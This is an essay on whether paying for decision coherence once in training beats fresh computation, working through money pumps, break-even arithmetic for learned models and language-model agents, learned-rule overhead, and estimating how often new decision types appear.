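# New decisions and the limits of paying for coherence once, during training

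## What it means to pay for coherence once, and the objection from new decisions

An agent, such as a person, a company or a piece of software, can judge each of its decisions sensibly and still lose out overall because the decisions conflict. Decision theorists call a set of choices or beliefs coherent when they fit together as if the agent were maximizing a single expected utility, so that no series of trades it accepts guarantees it a loss. Coherence takes computation. An agent can do most of that computation in advance, during training, so that each later decision takes little, or it can work out each decision when it comes up.

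Paying for coherence once, by doing the work during training, is called amortization. It seems efficient when the same sorts of decision recur. A natural objection is that an agent in a changing, open-ended world mostly meets decisions that its training never covered. If so, the agent will seldom use the answers it worked out in training and will have to think afresh anyway.

### A money pump, and the cost of avoiding one

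*Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022) sets the standard example of incoherence in a dean's office in 1955. A new hire holds contract A, a full professorship at $5,000. Contract B is an associate professorship at $5,500, and contract C is an assistant professorship at $6,000. The hire prefers A to B and B to C, because the better title is worth more to them than $500, but prefers C to A, because $1,000 is worth more to them than the title. The hire pays the dean $20 to swap A for C, another $20 to swap C for B, and another $20 to swap B for A. The hire now has the original contract and $60 less, and is willing to make the same trades again.

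Each swap was an improvement by the hire's own standards. The problem is the combination of the three preferences, since no numbers assigned to the contracts can make A higher than B, B higher than C and C higher than A. Numbers that represent preferences in this way are called utilities. When outcomes are uncertain, expected utility theory ranks options by multiplying the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adding the results. The axioms of completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity together entail the theory for options with finitely many outcomes. Gustafsson finds compelling money pumps against agents who violate any of the first three axioms, and something just short of one for continuity. The axioms don't require any particular tastes. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* (2017), which uses the same example with pizza toppings and a one-cent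 fee, points out that a customer could avoid the problem with any of the six possible rankings of three toppings.

In the dean's version, a hire who knows all three offers in advance can avoid paying to return to A by reasoning backward from the last offer. Once at B, the hire would pay to return to A, so accepting B really means paying for A, and the hire would rather stop at C. But Gustafsson rearranges the offers so that foresight no longer helps. The hire can first pay to keep A for good. A hire who declines may take B, and one who declines that as well chooses between C and A for free. At the last step the hire would take C, so the middle step is really a choice between B and C, and the hire would take B. The first step is therefore a choice between B and paying for A, and the hire pays, although turning down every trade would have left them with A for free.

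Checking three contracts for a cycle takes a moment, but the work grows quickly when many decisions affect one another. Thirty yes-or-no choices allow about a billion combinations. *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* acknowledges that perfect coherence usually takes too much computation in complicated problems.

Camara (2021), in *Computationally Tractable Choice*, turns this concession into a theorem. He considers a decision-maker who cares about many quantities at once, such as the income from each of a large number of assets, and whose procedure for choosing must run in time that grows at most polynomially with the length of the menu's description. Computer scientists use that limit to separate problems that machines can plausibly solve from those they cannot. Given standard conjectures such as P ≠ NP, Camara proves that no procedure within this limit can maximize expected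 utility unless the utility function is separable, meaning that it can be split almost entirely into independent parts. If the quantities are interchangeable, the function must be a sum of one term per quantity, which rules out an investor who cares about total income and dislikes risk. For other cases, Camara allows a looser condition under which some choices may depend on others, but not on too many.

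His result concerns the hardest menus as menus grow, so it does not show how much computation a particular decision will take. It does explain why the computation needed for coherence is worth arguing about. It also has a corollary, which Camara calls a choice trilemma. For many objectives, a decision-maker with limited computing time can satisfy the expected utility axioms or guarantee a decent fraction of the best possible payoff, but not both. Such an agent is sometimes better off tolerating some incoherence. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) applies the theorem to the debate about making AI systems serve human wishes, citing it as a reason to doubt that intractable utility functions describe people. Its example is someone who prefers road networks on which a travelling salesman can make a cheap enough round trip. A person could hold that preference and still find that checking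 whether a given network satisfies it takes a great deal of computation.

### Tables, trained policies and planners

The simplest way to do work only once is to store the result. *Coherence of Caches and Agents*, an essay on what coherence amounts to in simple programs, starts with the Fibonacci numbers, each of which is the sum of the two before it. A naive program computes a number by calling itself for the two earlier ones, and each of those calls makes two more. Computing entry 30 this way takes about 2.7 million calls, nearly all of them repeats. A program that stores each result in a table computes 31 values and looks up the rest.

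The essay then considers a table used to make decisions. A player holds a whole number from 0 to 99 and has ten turns to change it, each time by one of four operations (adding 2 and subtracting 1 are two of them). Every final number has a fixed worth. A player who waits until the game starts and then tries every sequence of moves must check about a million of them from a single starting number. The player could instead prepare a table beforehand, working backward from the last turn and recording the best score reachable from every number at every turn. The table has 1,100 entries, each needing at most four look-ups to fill in, and once it is complete, a game from any starting number takes almost no computation.

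One can check a table like this for coherence entry by entry. The four operations turn 23 into 23, 25, 22 or 70, so the entry for 23 at turn 5 has to equal the largest of the entries for those four numbers at turn 6. If every entry passes this test and the final column matches the worth of the final numbers, a player who always moves to the highest next entry gets the best possible score. Making thousands of future choices fit together takes the most work, and that work is finished before the first game. But the table has no entry for 137, so a player who meets that number in a larger version of the game has to search again.

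Amortization means doing a large amount of computation once, in training, so that many later decisions need little. Fresh computation means search, planning or reasoning done at the moment of decision for that decision alone. Most agents of interest face far too many situations to list in a table, so they use a policy, a trained function that takes in a description of the situation and returns an action. The opposite design is a planner, which builds a new tree of possible moves and their consequences for each decision and picks the best branch it finds.

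Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, describes both designs with one formula. In each situation x, the problem is to find the y that minimizes some objective f(y; x). A solver searches for that y every time, while an amortized model learns the mapping from x to the best y across many situations and then predicts the answer without evaluating f. In one of his examples, a network that had learned to compress images of handwritten digits took 0.4 milliseconds to predict answers for a batch of 1,024 problems, while solving them from scratch to the same quality took 8 seconds. These times exclude training. According to Amos, pure prediction tends to work best when the solutions vary predictably with the situation, the space of answers is fairly small, and the spread of situations "isn't too large".

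That last condition raises the question of what counts as the same decision. A decision type is a class of decisions that one learned answer or rule can handle. In the number game, a type is a single square of the table. A trained policy uses one function for neighbouring situations, so its types are broader, and nobody can simply read off their boundaries.

### From the study of minds to AI agents

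Psychologists came to the distinction through a puzzle about efficiency. Many theories of human reasoning assume that the brain has a general-purpose procedure for working out probabilities. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, observed that such procedures are memoryless. They treat every question independently, which keeps one answer from contaminating another but means that answering the same question twice takes as much work as answering two different ones. Human vision is clearly more efficient. Most people struggle to find the dalmatian in a well-known blotchy photograph the first time they see it, but once they have found it, they recognize it instantly.

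Gershman and Goodman thought exact repetition was rare, and their case did not depend on it. As the head and eyes move, the brain keeps receiving slightly different images, and an old answer may be slightly wrong for each. They saw the problem of amortized inference as how to reuse past work flexibly across related questions. The simplest solution they proposed was to store the answers to sub-questions and combine them. For example, someone who has already worked out how likely an officer is to defect, given what his subordinates did, can use that result in a later calculation about the general. In experiments, they found signs that people do reuse answers this way.

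Reusing earlier computation reduces accuracy. According to *Amortized Hypothesis Generation* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2017), a procedure that assumes nothing about which questions will come gives up the chance to reuse its work, while one that does reuse it gains efficiency but takes on some bias. In the paper's experiments, subjects' answers to one fixed question shifted with the wording of the question before it. This is a problem for an agent that wants coherent beliefs, because answers that save computation but depend on the order of the questions are also a source of incoherence.

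The same contrast entered the discussion of AI agents through Beren's post *Deconfusing Direct vs Amortised Optimization*, written as part of his work at the AI safety company Conjecture. By "direct" optimization he means computing a solution anew for each problem, and his standard example is a program that searches a tree of moves. "Amortised" optimization means learning a function that maps problems directly to solutions, using a dataset of problems and good solutions. To separate the two, he imagines optimizers with unlimited computing power. A direct optimizer would find the best solution to the problem in front of it. An amortised one would produce the best guess possible from the solutions in its data, and if the data contain nothing like the true solution, more computing power does not help.

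The objection from new decisions relies heavily on Beren's conclusion that an amortised agent's performance outside its training data depends "entirely on the generalization capabilities of the underlying function approximator". The function approximator is the network or other model fitted during training. Beren thinks current neural networks almost certainly cannot generalize arbitrarily far. By contrast, a planner can depart from its earlier behaviour as far as its computing budget allows.

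Yet he expected advanced systems to be mostly amortised. He predicted hybrids that rely mainly on learned answers and add some search, because amortising saves so much computation and because people seem to work this way, acting on habit in familiar tasks and planning when a task is new and hard. He said he was highly uncertain about this. Hybrids already existed when he wrote. The Go program AlphaGo uses learned judgements to decide which moves to search and to evaluate positions without playing them out. Language models that reason at length before they answer also fit the forecast, and Beren had noted that prompting a model to think step by step elicits a basic kind of planning. Readers of the post disputed how sharply learned answers can be separated from search. Some suspected that a trained network might do something close to search internally while producing what looks like a single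 learned answer.

### The argument, and what it leaves unsaid

With these terms the objection can be put in four lines:

1. Amortization pays through reuse: later decisions have to draw on the computation done in training.
2. Reuse needs decision types that recur.
3. Advanced agents in open-ended worlds meet mostly new decision types.
4. So such agents must compute afresh to stay coherent.

Premise 1 is close to arithmetic, since a large initial effort divided among few uses is still large per use. Lin, Snell and colleagues (2025) measured a version of this in *Sleep-time Compute*. They had language models process the background of a mathematics problem before receiving any questions, so that several questions could share the preparation. With ten questions per background, the average cost per question fell by up to 2.5 times; with fewer, preparation was less favourable. Part of the saving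 arises because they priced computation done while a user waits at ten times the rate of computation done beforehand. Preparation improved accuracy most when the question was easy to predict from the background.

The same experiment is a problem for premise 2, though. The ten questions were different, but they had a background in common, and that was enough. If premise 2 means that the same decision must recur, it is false of Lin and colleagues' models and of the people Gershman and Goodman describe. If it means only that decisions must have something useful in common, then premise 3 has to be the much stronger claim that most decisions in an open-ended world share nothing useful with earlier ones. Whether a decision counts as new depends on how narrowly its type is defined. The dean's second offer is new if the type is "C for B at $20, this afternoon" and familiar if the type is "a swap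 for a fee". The argument fails if it defines types narrowly for premise 3 and broadly for premise 2.

So the argument depends on the assumption that training on old types of decision doesn't help at all with new ones. Beren's remark about function approximators doesn't establish this, because it links performance on new cases to how well the model generalizes without specifying how well that is. A network that generalizes well enough would give coherent answers to many decisions it wasn't trained on, and experiments are needed to find out whether a given network does.

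It also assumes that training can supply only answers. Amos describes a middle class of "semi-amortized" models, which learn a good starting point or a good way to improve a guess, then work on the actual problem for a few steps. AlphaGo's learned judgements help its search in a similar way. An agent trained this way still computes afresh for each new decision, as the conclusion requires, but it also uses what it learned in training. One reader of Beren's post asked how to classify writing a program that solves the problem, which has no obvious place in the two-way split.

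I find it easiest to overlook the assumption that fresh computation produces coherence at all. The hire in Gustafsson's rearranged example plans flawlessly but still pays for a contract that was free, because the planning starts from circular preferences. Even an agent with sound preferences can seldom carry out the full calculation, if Camara is right, and separate approximate calculations may conflict with one another. Coherence is a relation among decisions, so working on each in isolation does not enforce it. Open-ended worlds also make planning difficult. Beren reports that direct optimization struggles where there are very many possible states and actions, where chance plays a large part, and where the agent sees only some of what matters. The conditions that leave an agent without a stored answer also increase the computation needed to search for one.

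Judging the argument for a particular agent therefore takes several steps. The first is to find how many times the agent must use its training before it saves more computation than it took. The next are to measure how many of the agent's decisions are new and to test whether what it learned carries over to types it never trained on. Then come the limits on what it can store, and the effects of a changing world and of opponents who adapt. After that, the question is whether the agent could learn a method of deciding instead of answers, and when it should use that method. The last step is to check that its fresh computation produces coherent choices, since otherwise the extra computation has no advantage over relying on learned answers.

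## Working out how many uses make training pay

Training pays for itself once the number of later decisions that use it reaches F/S. F is the up-front cost, which covers everything the agent's builders spend before the first use, including the cost of making the solved examples that a model learns from. S is their net saving each time the agent uses a learned answer instead of computing one from scratch.

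### The terms of the sum

Suppose that a fresh computation costs c. It may still give a wrong answer, or one that conflicts with the agent's other choices, so it also has an expected loss, e, which is the chance of each such error multiplied by what the error would cost. A learned answer has its own cost and expected loss, c′ and e′. Over N decisions, computing afresh costs N × (c + e), while paying once costs F + N × (c′ + e′). The two totals are equal at the break-even number, N*:

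N* = F / S, where S = (c + e) − (c′ + e′)

Everything has to be in the same unit, usually money. If learned answers are cheap but often wrong, S can be zero or negative, and then no number of uses repays the training. Leaving out e′ makes training look better than it is, and leaving out e does the same for fresh computation. The formula also treats all uses alike, although some types of decision come up much more often than others and learned answers can go out of date.

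An agent can also tolerate the incoherence, neither training nor computing afresh. This takes no computation but has its own expected loss, which the comparison should include. Suppose training costs $10,000, a learned answer costs 5 cents and a fresh computation costs 55 cents, with expected losses included in both per-decision figures. Training saves 50 cents per decision over computing afresh, so it breaks even after 20,000 decisions. But if tolerating the incoherence costs only 15 cents per decision on average, the agent has no reason to compute afresh. Training then saves only 10 cents per decision and breaks even after 100,000. It never breaks even if tolerating the incoherence costs less than 5 cents per decision.

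Under Camara's trilemma, an agent with limited computing time may do better by violating the axioms, which is a reason to take this option seriously. The loss from incoherence is hard to estimate, since an incoherent choice that nobody exploits may do no harm.

### A causal model that breaks even at 62 tasks

Mahajan, Gladrow and colleagues (2024), in *Amortized Inference of Causal Models via Conditional Fixed-Point Iterations*, give figures that fit the formula well. They infer how the variables in a dataset affect one another, given the data and a diagram of which variables influence which. An existing method, FiP, trains a new neural network for each dataset, which takes 30 minutes on average. They instead trained a single network, Cond-FiP, on about four million artificial datasets, and it infers the relationships in a new dataset without further training.

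Training Cond-FiP took 30 hours, or 1,800 minutes, and each task then takes at most one minute, compared with 30 minutes for FiP. Cond-FiP therefore saves at least 29 minutes per task and makes up its training time after about 62 tasks (1,800 ÷ 29). For the 360 tasks in their main results, Mahajan and colleagues put the totals at 36 hours for Cond-FiP and about 180 hours for FiP.

This sum includes only computing time. Leaving out the losses matters little here, because Cond-FiP was about as accurate as methods trained separately on each dataset, and more accurate when the datasets were small. Its accuracy fell as the noise in the data differed more from the kind it had trained on, and for such tasks the sum would need an extra loss. If generating the artificial datasets took time beyond the 30 hours, F should include that time, and every extra 29 minutes raises the break-even number by one.

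The comparison also depends on what counts as a use. Mahajan and colleagues had 120 test datasets and three kinds of evaluation, which makes 360 combinations. If these are the 360 tasks, and if one FiP network could serve all three evaluations of a dataset, then training a new network for each dataset would take 120 runs, or 60 hours. Cond-FiP would still be ahead, but by a factor of less than two instead of five.

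The example is about how long inference takes, not about coherence. Mahajan and colleagues measured prediction errors but did not test whether decisions based on the answers would fit together. Still, every test dataset was new to the network, and the network saved time on each one.

### Break-even figures for language-model agents

*Inference-Time Distillation* (Sarukkai, Gupta and colleagues, 2025) does a similar analysis for agents built on language models. An expensive model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, solved a few hundred tasks, and the researchers stored a record of each solution. A cheaper model, GPT-4.1-mini, then worked on other tasks. At each step, the system gave the cheaper model the most relevant stored examples and had it propose three actions. If the three agreed, the agent went ahead, and if they differed, the expensive model handled that step. The researchers didn't retrain a network,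 but the cost has the same structure, with one large payment followed by cheaper decisions.

They tested this on ALFWorld, a set of simulated household tasks, and AppWorld, where agents write code to operate everyday apps such as email and calendars.

| | ALFWorld | AppWorld |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of the solved examples | $29.50 (500 tasks) | $86.73 (147 tasks) |
| Expensive model alone, per task | $0.059 | $0.59 |
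| Cheap model with examples, per task | $0.024 | $0.17 |
| Break-even number | 843 | 207 |
| Success rate, expensive model alone | 89% | 83% |
| Success rate, cheap model with examples | 96% | 66% |
| Tasks in the test | 134 | 168 |

The paper's headline savings, a factor of 2.5 on ALFWorld and 3.5 on AppWorld, leave out the cost of the solved examples. Sarukkai and colleagues say so, and they include that cost in their break-even figures. A break-even calculation without it would be wrong, because on this accounting it is the whole of F. In a large batch job, however, the tasks that the expensive model solves first may be ones that needed doing anyway. The examples then add almost nothing to the bill, and the method starts saving money almost at once.

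Another error is to count planned uses instead of actual ones. Sarukkai and colleagues calculate savings of more than $34,900 on a million ALFWorld tasks and $419,000 on a million AppWorld tasks, but neither test had enough tasks to break even. On ALFWorld, the examples and the 134 test tasks cost about $33, while the expensive model would have done those tasks for about $8. On AppWorld, the totals were about $115 and $99. The researchers acknowledge that few academic benchmarks are large enough to show the savings they expect in practice. Anyone considering the method needs a realistic forecast of how many tasks there will be before the job ends or the design changes.

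The break-even calculation also leaves out the cheap model's lower success rate on AppWorld. Suppose each failed task costs its owner V dollars beyond the computing bill. The cheap model fails 17 more tasks in every hundred, so the saving per task falls from $0.42 to $0.42 − 0.17V. If a failure costs $1, the break-even number rises from 207 to about 347. If it costs more than about $2.47, the method never breaks even. A botched calendar entry might cost less than that, but a payment to the wrong person could easily cost more.

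A more cautious version sent all the hardest tasks to the expensive model. It succeeded on 78% of tasks at 71% of the expensive model's cost. By the same arithmetic, it breaks even later, after about 507 tasks, but remains worthwhile until a failure costs about $3.40. It requires someone to know in advance which tasks are hard.

On ALFWorld, the cheap model failed less often than the expensive one, so counting each failure as a $1 loss lowers the break-even number from 843 uses to about 281. The lower failure rate seems to come more from the examples than from the choice of model, since the expensive model reached 94% success when it had them too.

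### Deciding how much to work out in advance

So far the amount of preparation has been fixed. In *The Compilation of Decision Models* (1989), Heckerman, Breese and Horvitz asked how much is worth doing. They considered a system that must decide whether to act, for example by treating a patient, when it can't directly observe whether the patient has the disease. It has up to m pieces of evidence, each either present or absent. The system weights each piece by how strongly it favours the disease, adds up the weights, and acts if the total passes a threshold.

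To compile the decision, the designers choose n of the m pieces of evidence, work out the best action for every combination, and store the results in a table. The system then only has to look up the answer. With yes-or-no evidence, n pieces give 2ⁿ combinations, so each added piece doubles the table's size. The recommendations are also less accurate because they don't use the evidence that the designers left out.

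Heckerman and colleagues compare the two courses over the whole life of the system. Computing is the better choice if

r × (V₁ − D₁) − M₁ ≥ r × (V₂ − D₂) − M₂

V₁ is the expected value of a computed decision, D₁ is the loss from the delay while the system computes it, and M₁ is the cost of memory. V₂, D₂ and M₂ are the same quantities for the table. The lifetime factor, r, converts the value of one decision into the present value of all the decisions the system will make. It equals the number of uses if every decision counts equally, and is smaller if later decisions count for less. The loss from delay may depend on whether the diagnosis is true, since a slow answer does more harm if the patient is having a heart attack.

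The inequality has the same structure as the break-even sum, with the table's memory as the main resource needed up front. The inequality leaves out the work of filling in the table, which also grows with the number of entries. Counting that work would make compiling less attractive.

The same comparison determines whether to include one more piece of evidence. Let v be the improvement in the average decision from including it, minus the cost of the slightly longer look-up. The table grows from 2ⁿ entries to 2ⁿ⁺¹, which adds 2ⁿ entries. If each costs k to store, the new piece is worth including only if

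r × v > k × 2ⁿ

Taking logarithms gives n < log₂(rv/k). If v stays constant, doubling the lifetime factor justifies one more piece of evidence, and going from a thousand uses to a million justifies about ten more. In practice n would probably grow more slowly, because designers would include the most informative pieces first, so v would fall as they add more.

How much this matters depends on how informative the evidence is. When a few pieces were very informative, Heckerman and colleagues found that a table using about 16 pieces, with 65,536 entries, lost less than 1% of the value of full computation. When the evidence was mostly weak, the same accuracy took about 50 pieces and more than a quadrillion entries. Extra uses don't help much when the table has to be that large.

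The doubling comes from storing every combination, and Heckerman and colleagues also consider a decision tree that avoids this. The tree stops at one piece of evidence if that is enough to justify acting, and includes more only where it could change the decision. Memory then grows with the number of branches the designers keep. Trained networks avoid a full table by using one function for many combinations, but the logarithmic rule doesn't predict how accurate that function will be.

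### When looking up an answer costs more than it saves

Finding out which of many learned rules applies to a situation can take much longer than looking something up in a table, and leaving this out of c′ is another common error. Steven Minton and others came across the problem in the 1980s while working on PRODIGY, a planning program that searches for a sequence of actions to reach a goal. PRODIGY analysed its own attempts and learned control rules from them, such as a rule to reject a choice that would lead to a dead end. During later searches it had to keep checking which rules applied.

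According to Minton, Carbonell and colleagues (1987), in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules*, the total benefit of applying such knowledge must outweigh the total cost of testing whether it applies. For a single rule, the condition is

average saving when the rule applies × how often it applies > average cost of checking it

Suppose a rule saves 100 milliseconds of search when it applies, but applies in only one check out of 50. It then saves an average of 2 milliseconds per check. If each check takes 3 milliseconds, the program runs faster without the rule. This became known as the utility problem. It also affects the break-even formula, because checking a rule takes time even when the rule turns out to be irrelevant.

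PRODIGY monitored each rule and discarded those that took more time to use than they saved. In a review of Minton's book *Learning Search Control Knowledge*, Zito-Wolf (1991) reports that PRODIGY typically kept only about 20% of the rules it generated. With those, it solved problems two to three times faster in all three test domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop), which was close to the speed-up from rules written by hand. Zito-Wolf expected the benefit to grow exponentially with the size of the problem, because good rules should cut the number of options at every step, but the results did not clearly show that.

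The monitoring was also unreliable. PRODIGY estimated a rule's saving from a single example and counted that amount each time the rule applied. It also ignored that two rules might save the same work. Gratch and DeJong (1992), in *COMPOSER*, point out that the result could be a planner up to ten times slower than the original. In their own system, the planner first checks when a new rule applies and records what it would have saved, without acting on it. COMPOSER adopts the rule only once the evidence of a benefit reaches a set level of confidence, 90% in their tests. It did better than the other learning systems in all three domains they tried, although in one of them it adopted no rules.

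Rules that are useful individually can also become a burden as they accumulate. In *Simple Selection of Utile Control Rules in Speedup Learning*, Holder and Chaudhry had a program keep every rule it learned. After each training problem, they measured how much work the program did on separate test problems. In a small language-parsing domain, the work was lowest after four training problems and then rose steadily. In an artificial domain of family relationships, it was lowest after three. In the break-even formula, c′ is constant, but here each new rule increased the work of using the others.

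This seems especially serious for an agent in an open-ended world. In *A Comparative Utility Analysis of Case-Based Reasoning and Control-Rule Learning Systems*, Francis and Ram work out when looking up stored knowledge takes more computation than it saves. Suppose a planner would examine 1,000 states without its rules and only 100 with them. It avoids 900 states but has to check its rules at each of the remaining 100, so the rules add to its total work if each check takes more than nine times the computation of an ordinary step. A program that retrieves one past solution at the start and then adapts it does only one look-up, which on the same figures could take up to 900 times the computation of a step. Francis and Ram note that a learner in an open world might never settle on a limited set of rules. Its library would then keep growing until checking the rules took as much computation as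 they saved. New decisions would harm such an agent in two ways, because it would use each rule less often and have more rules to search.

Kim and Rosenbloom have a good reply to part of this in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*. They call rules that take a lot of work to check an "avoidable defect in the learning procedure". In Soar, another general problem-solving program, they compared the work of checking a learned rule with the work of solving the original problem. They found that Soar's learning method discarded information that had made the original solution efficient. For example, it dropped the guidance about which paths to try first, so checking the rule could involve searching paths that the program had originally skipped. After changing the method to keep this information, they proved that using a learned rule never takes more work than the problem solving it replaces.

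In experiments that Kim and Rosenbloom published in 1996, whether learning saved time depended on how the learned rules were written. On a set of path-finding problems, the program took 0.46 seconds on average without learning. Rules written as a flat list of conditions raised this to 1.42 seconds, while rules that kept the structure of the original solution lowered it to 0.34 seconds. On a puzzle about placing numbers in a square, the flat version ran out of memory while learning its first rule. The structured version took 0.50 seconds, compared with 4.51 seconds without learning.

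Their proof limits the work of checking each rule, but not the whole library. For the library, they cite Robert Doorenbos, who found that a system could learn more than a million rules while the work of checking them grew more slowly than their number. Francis and Ram had assumed that this work grows in proportion to the number of rules, so his result makes their threshold much harder to reach. Under either result, a rule that never applies is still not worth keeping, because it saves no work, however little it takes to check.

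A trained network of fixed size largely avoids the problem, because the computation needed for an answer doesn't grow with the number of training examples. Agents that retrieve stored examples do have to search for them. Sarukkai and colleagues leave this search out of their costs, which is reasonable with a few hundred entries. They do include the larger cost of having the model read the retrieved examples. On ALFWorld, raising the number of retrieved examples from four to ten increased the cost by 76% and the success rate by only about 1.5 percentage points.

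### What falling prices change

A general fall in the price of computation doesn't change the computing part of the break-even number. If the price of all computation halves, F halves and so does the saving on each use, so Cond-FiP would still break even at 62 tasks. Fresh computation becomes cheaper, but so does training, and whichever was cheaper before remains cheaper.

Losses from errors don't fall with the price of computing. On AppWorld, with a cost of $1 per failure, the break-even number was about 347. Halving all computing prices reduces F to about $43 and the computing saving to $0.21 per task. The extra failures still cost $0.17 per task, so the net saving is only $0.04 and the break-even number rises to about 1,084. Once prices fall below about 40% of the original, the method no longer pays. On ALFWorld, where the cheap model failed less often, halving prices lowers the break-even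 number from about 281 to 169. Cheaper computing therefore favours whichever option makes fewer costly mistakes. Labour costs may not fall either. If people have to write or check the solved examples, F falls more slowly than S and the break-even number rises.

Prices may also fall unevenly. In October 2025, a million input tokens (the word fragments that language models read and write) cost $3.00 for Claude Sonnet 4.5, $0.40 for GPT-4.1-mini and $0.13 for the open model Llama-3.3-70B. Halving only Claude's price would make the solved examples cheaper but remove most of the saving from switching to GPT-4.1-mini. On ALFWorld, with failures left out, the break-even number would rise from 843 to roughly 2,400.

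Token prices can be misleading, because models differ in how many tokens they use and how often they succeed. GPT-4.1-mini's input price was less than a seventh of Claude's, but without stored examples it averaged 27 steps per ALFWorld task, compared with Claude's 12, and succeeded only 18% of the time. Dividing the cost of an attempt by the success rate gives about 10 cents per completed task for GPT-4.1-mini and 6.6 cents for Claude. With the examples and occasional help from Claude, GPT-4.1-mini's cost fell to 2.5 cents. On AppWorld, GPT-4.1-mini was already cheaper without examples, at about 18 cents per completed task compared with 71 for Claude. The examples raised its success rate from 28% to 66%, but also raised its cost per completed task to about 26 cents. Whether the higher success rate justifies the extra 8 cents or so depends on how much a failure costs.

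## Measuring how much of the decision stream is new

Training an agent for a type of decision is worthwhile only if that type comes up often enough. The agent's log of past decisions records how often each type has come up. We can also use the log to estimate how often the agent will meet types that aren't in it yet.

### Estimating novelty from a log

Suppose a shop has a software agent that decides refund requests, and the shop sorts the requests into types by product, reason and price bracket. After 10,000 decisions, 1,800 types have come up exactly once. The Good-Turing estimate, which grew out of Alan Turing and I. J. Good's codebreaking work in the Second World War, divides the second number by the first:

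types seen exactly once ÷ all decisions seen = 1,800 ÷ 10,000 = 18%

So there is about an 18% chance that the next request will be of a type the agent has never seen. Statisticians call this probability the missing mass.

To see why this works, we can remove one decision from the log and check whether the other 9,999 include its type. They don't if the type came up only once, which is true of 1,800 decisions, so 18% of the decisions would have been new to an agent that had seen all the others. If type i has probability pᵢ and the n decisions are independent, the expected number of one-off types divided by n is the sum of pᵢ(1 − pᵢ)^(n−1) over all types, which is exactly the expected missing mass after n − 1 decisions.

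*Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) gives an upper bound of about 0.617/n on the estimate's mean squared error, whatever the probabilities of the types. For 10,000 decisions, the typical error is at most 0.8 percentage points, so the 18% estimate is fairly precise.

The error can still be large relative to a small estimate. If only ten types had come up once, the estimate would be 0.1%, but by chance the count could easily have been six or fourteen. *Concentration inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no method can estimate the missing mass with small relative error for every possible stream.

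Decisions in real logs also aren't independent, because similar ones tend to come in bursts. If a customer sends the same odd request three times in an afternoon, its type no longer counts as a one-off, even if nobody ever sends it again, so the estimate is too low. The shop can check for this by listing the types in the first 9,000 decisions and counting how many of the last 1,000 don't fit any of them.

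### How far ahead a log can predict

The Good-Turing estimate applies to the next decision. New types become rarer as the log grows, so 18% would be too high for the next million decisions.

Orlitsky, Suresh and Wu (2015), in *Estimating the number of unseen species*, study how far ahead such predictions can go. Their opening example is a naturalist named Corbet, who spent two years trapping butterflies in Malaya in the early 1940s. He caught 118 species once, 74 twice, 44 three times, and so on, and asked the statistician R. A. Fisher how many new species another two years would bring. I. J. Good and George Toulmin later improved on Fisher's answer with a simple alternating sum:

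118 − 74 + 44 − 24 + … − 12 + 6 = 75

For a future period t times as long as the past one, their method multiplies the number of species caught i times by tⁱ before adding and subtracting the results. It works well when t is 1 or less. For a log of 10,000 decisions, the predicted number of new decision types in the next 10,000 should be within roughly 100 of the true number. According to *The Unseen Species Problem Revisited* (2026), no other method could reduce the worst-case error over this range by more than about half.

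Beyond that range, the method fails badly. If Corbet had asked about the next four years, t would be 2, and the last term in the sum would be 6 × 2¹⁵, or about 197,000 species. Orlitsky and colleagues fix this by cutting the sum off at a random point and averaging over the possible cut-offs. Their version can predict ahead for up to a multiple of log n times the period the record covers, and they prove that no method can do fundamentally better.

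Even within that limit, the guarantee weakens quickly. Up to a constant factor, their simplest bound on the squared error, as a fraction of the largest possible value, is n^(−1/t). For a log of 10,000 decisions, it is 0.01 when predicting the next 20,000 and 0.1 when predicting the next 40,000. Always guessing that half of the future decisions will bring a new type has a worst-case error of 0.25. To predict the next million decisions, the shop therefore needs both its log and an assumption about how quickly types become rarer.

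### What follows if types obey a power law

The usual assumption is that the frequencies of decision types follow a power law. If the types are numbered from most common to rarest, type i has probability C × i^(−z), where z is greater than 1 and C makes the probabilities add up to 1. A few types account for nearly all decisions when z is large, but when z is only slightly above 1, the distribution has a long tail of types that are each rare but together make up a large share of the stream.

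Suppose the agent will make N decisions, and that training for a type pays if the type is expected at least k times. Here k is the break-even number for adding one more type to the training. Type i is expected N × C × i^(−z) times, so training pays for the first m types, where

m = (CN/k)^(1/z)

The rest still need fresh computation. Adding up the probabilities of all types after m gives approximately C × m^(1−z) / (z − 1). Substituting for m gives the share of decisions that need fresh computation:

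share = [C^(1/z) / (z − 1)] × (N/k)^(−(z−1)/z)

The factor in square brackets doesn't depend on N, so as N grows, the share falls in proportion to (N/k)^(−(z−1)/z). The table gives the results for k = 100. The middle row uses z = 1.24 because a power law with that exponent would leave a missing mass of about 18% after 10,000 decisions, as in the shop's log.

| z | Types worth training, N = 1 million | Share needing fresh computation | Types worth training, N = 1 billion | Share needing fresh computation |
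|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 78 | 0.8% | 2,500 | 0.025% |
| 1.24 | 480 | 20% | 125,000 | 5% |
| 1.1 | 510 | 51% | 270,000 | 27% |

Halving the share of decisions that need fresh computation takes four times as many decisions at z = 2 and 2,048 times as many at z = 1.1. Training with less compute doesn't help much at z = 1.1 either. Even if a type had to come up only once to be worth training, about a third of a million decisions would still need fresh computation. So the objection from new decisions is strong for a stream with z near 1 and weak for one with z near 2.

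These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The power law holds for every type, and the list of types never ends. A finite list would leave less to fresh computation.
- The probabilities stay the same. A later section deals with streams that change.
- The designers know in advance which types will be common. If they have to find out from a log, they will miss some and train for others that don't recur.
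- Every type has the same break-even number, so all types cost the same to train for and save the same amount per use.
- Every decision counts equally, whatever is at stake.
- Training on one type doesn't help with any other.

The last assumption, that nothing carries over between types, matters most and is the most favourable to the objection. But Mahajan and colleagues' causal model saved time on datasets that were all new to it, so something must have carried over.

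### The same log can look new or repetitive

A figure for novelty means little unless it is given with the grain, which is how finely someone has divided the decisions into types. The shop sorted its 10,000 requests by product, reason and price bracket. If it had also used the customer's name and the time of the request, every type would have come up once and the Good-Turing estimate would have been 100%. If it had used only two types, "refund for a faulty item" and "any other refund", the estimate would have been zero.

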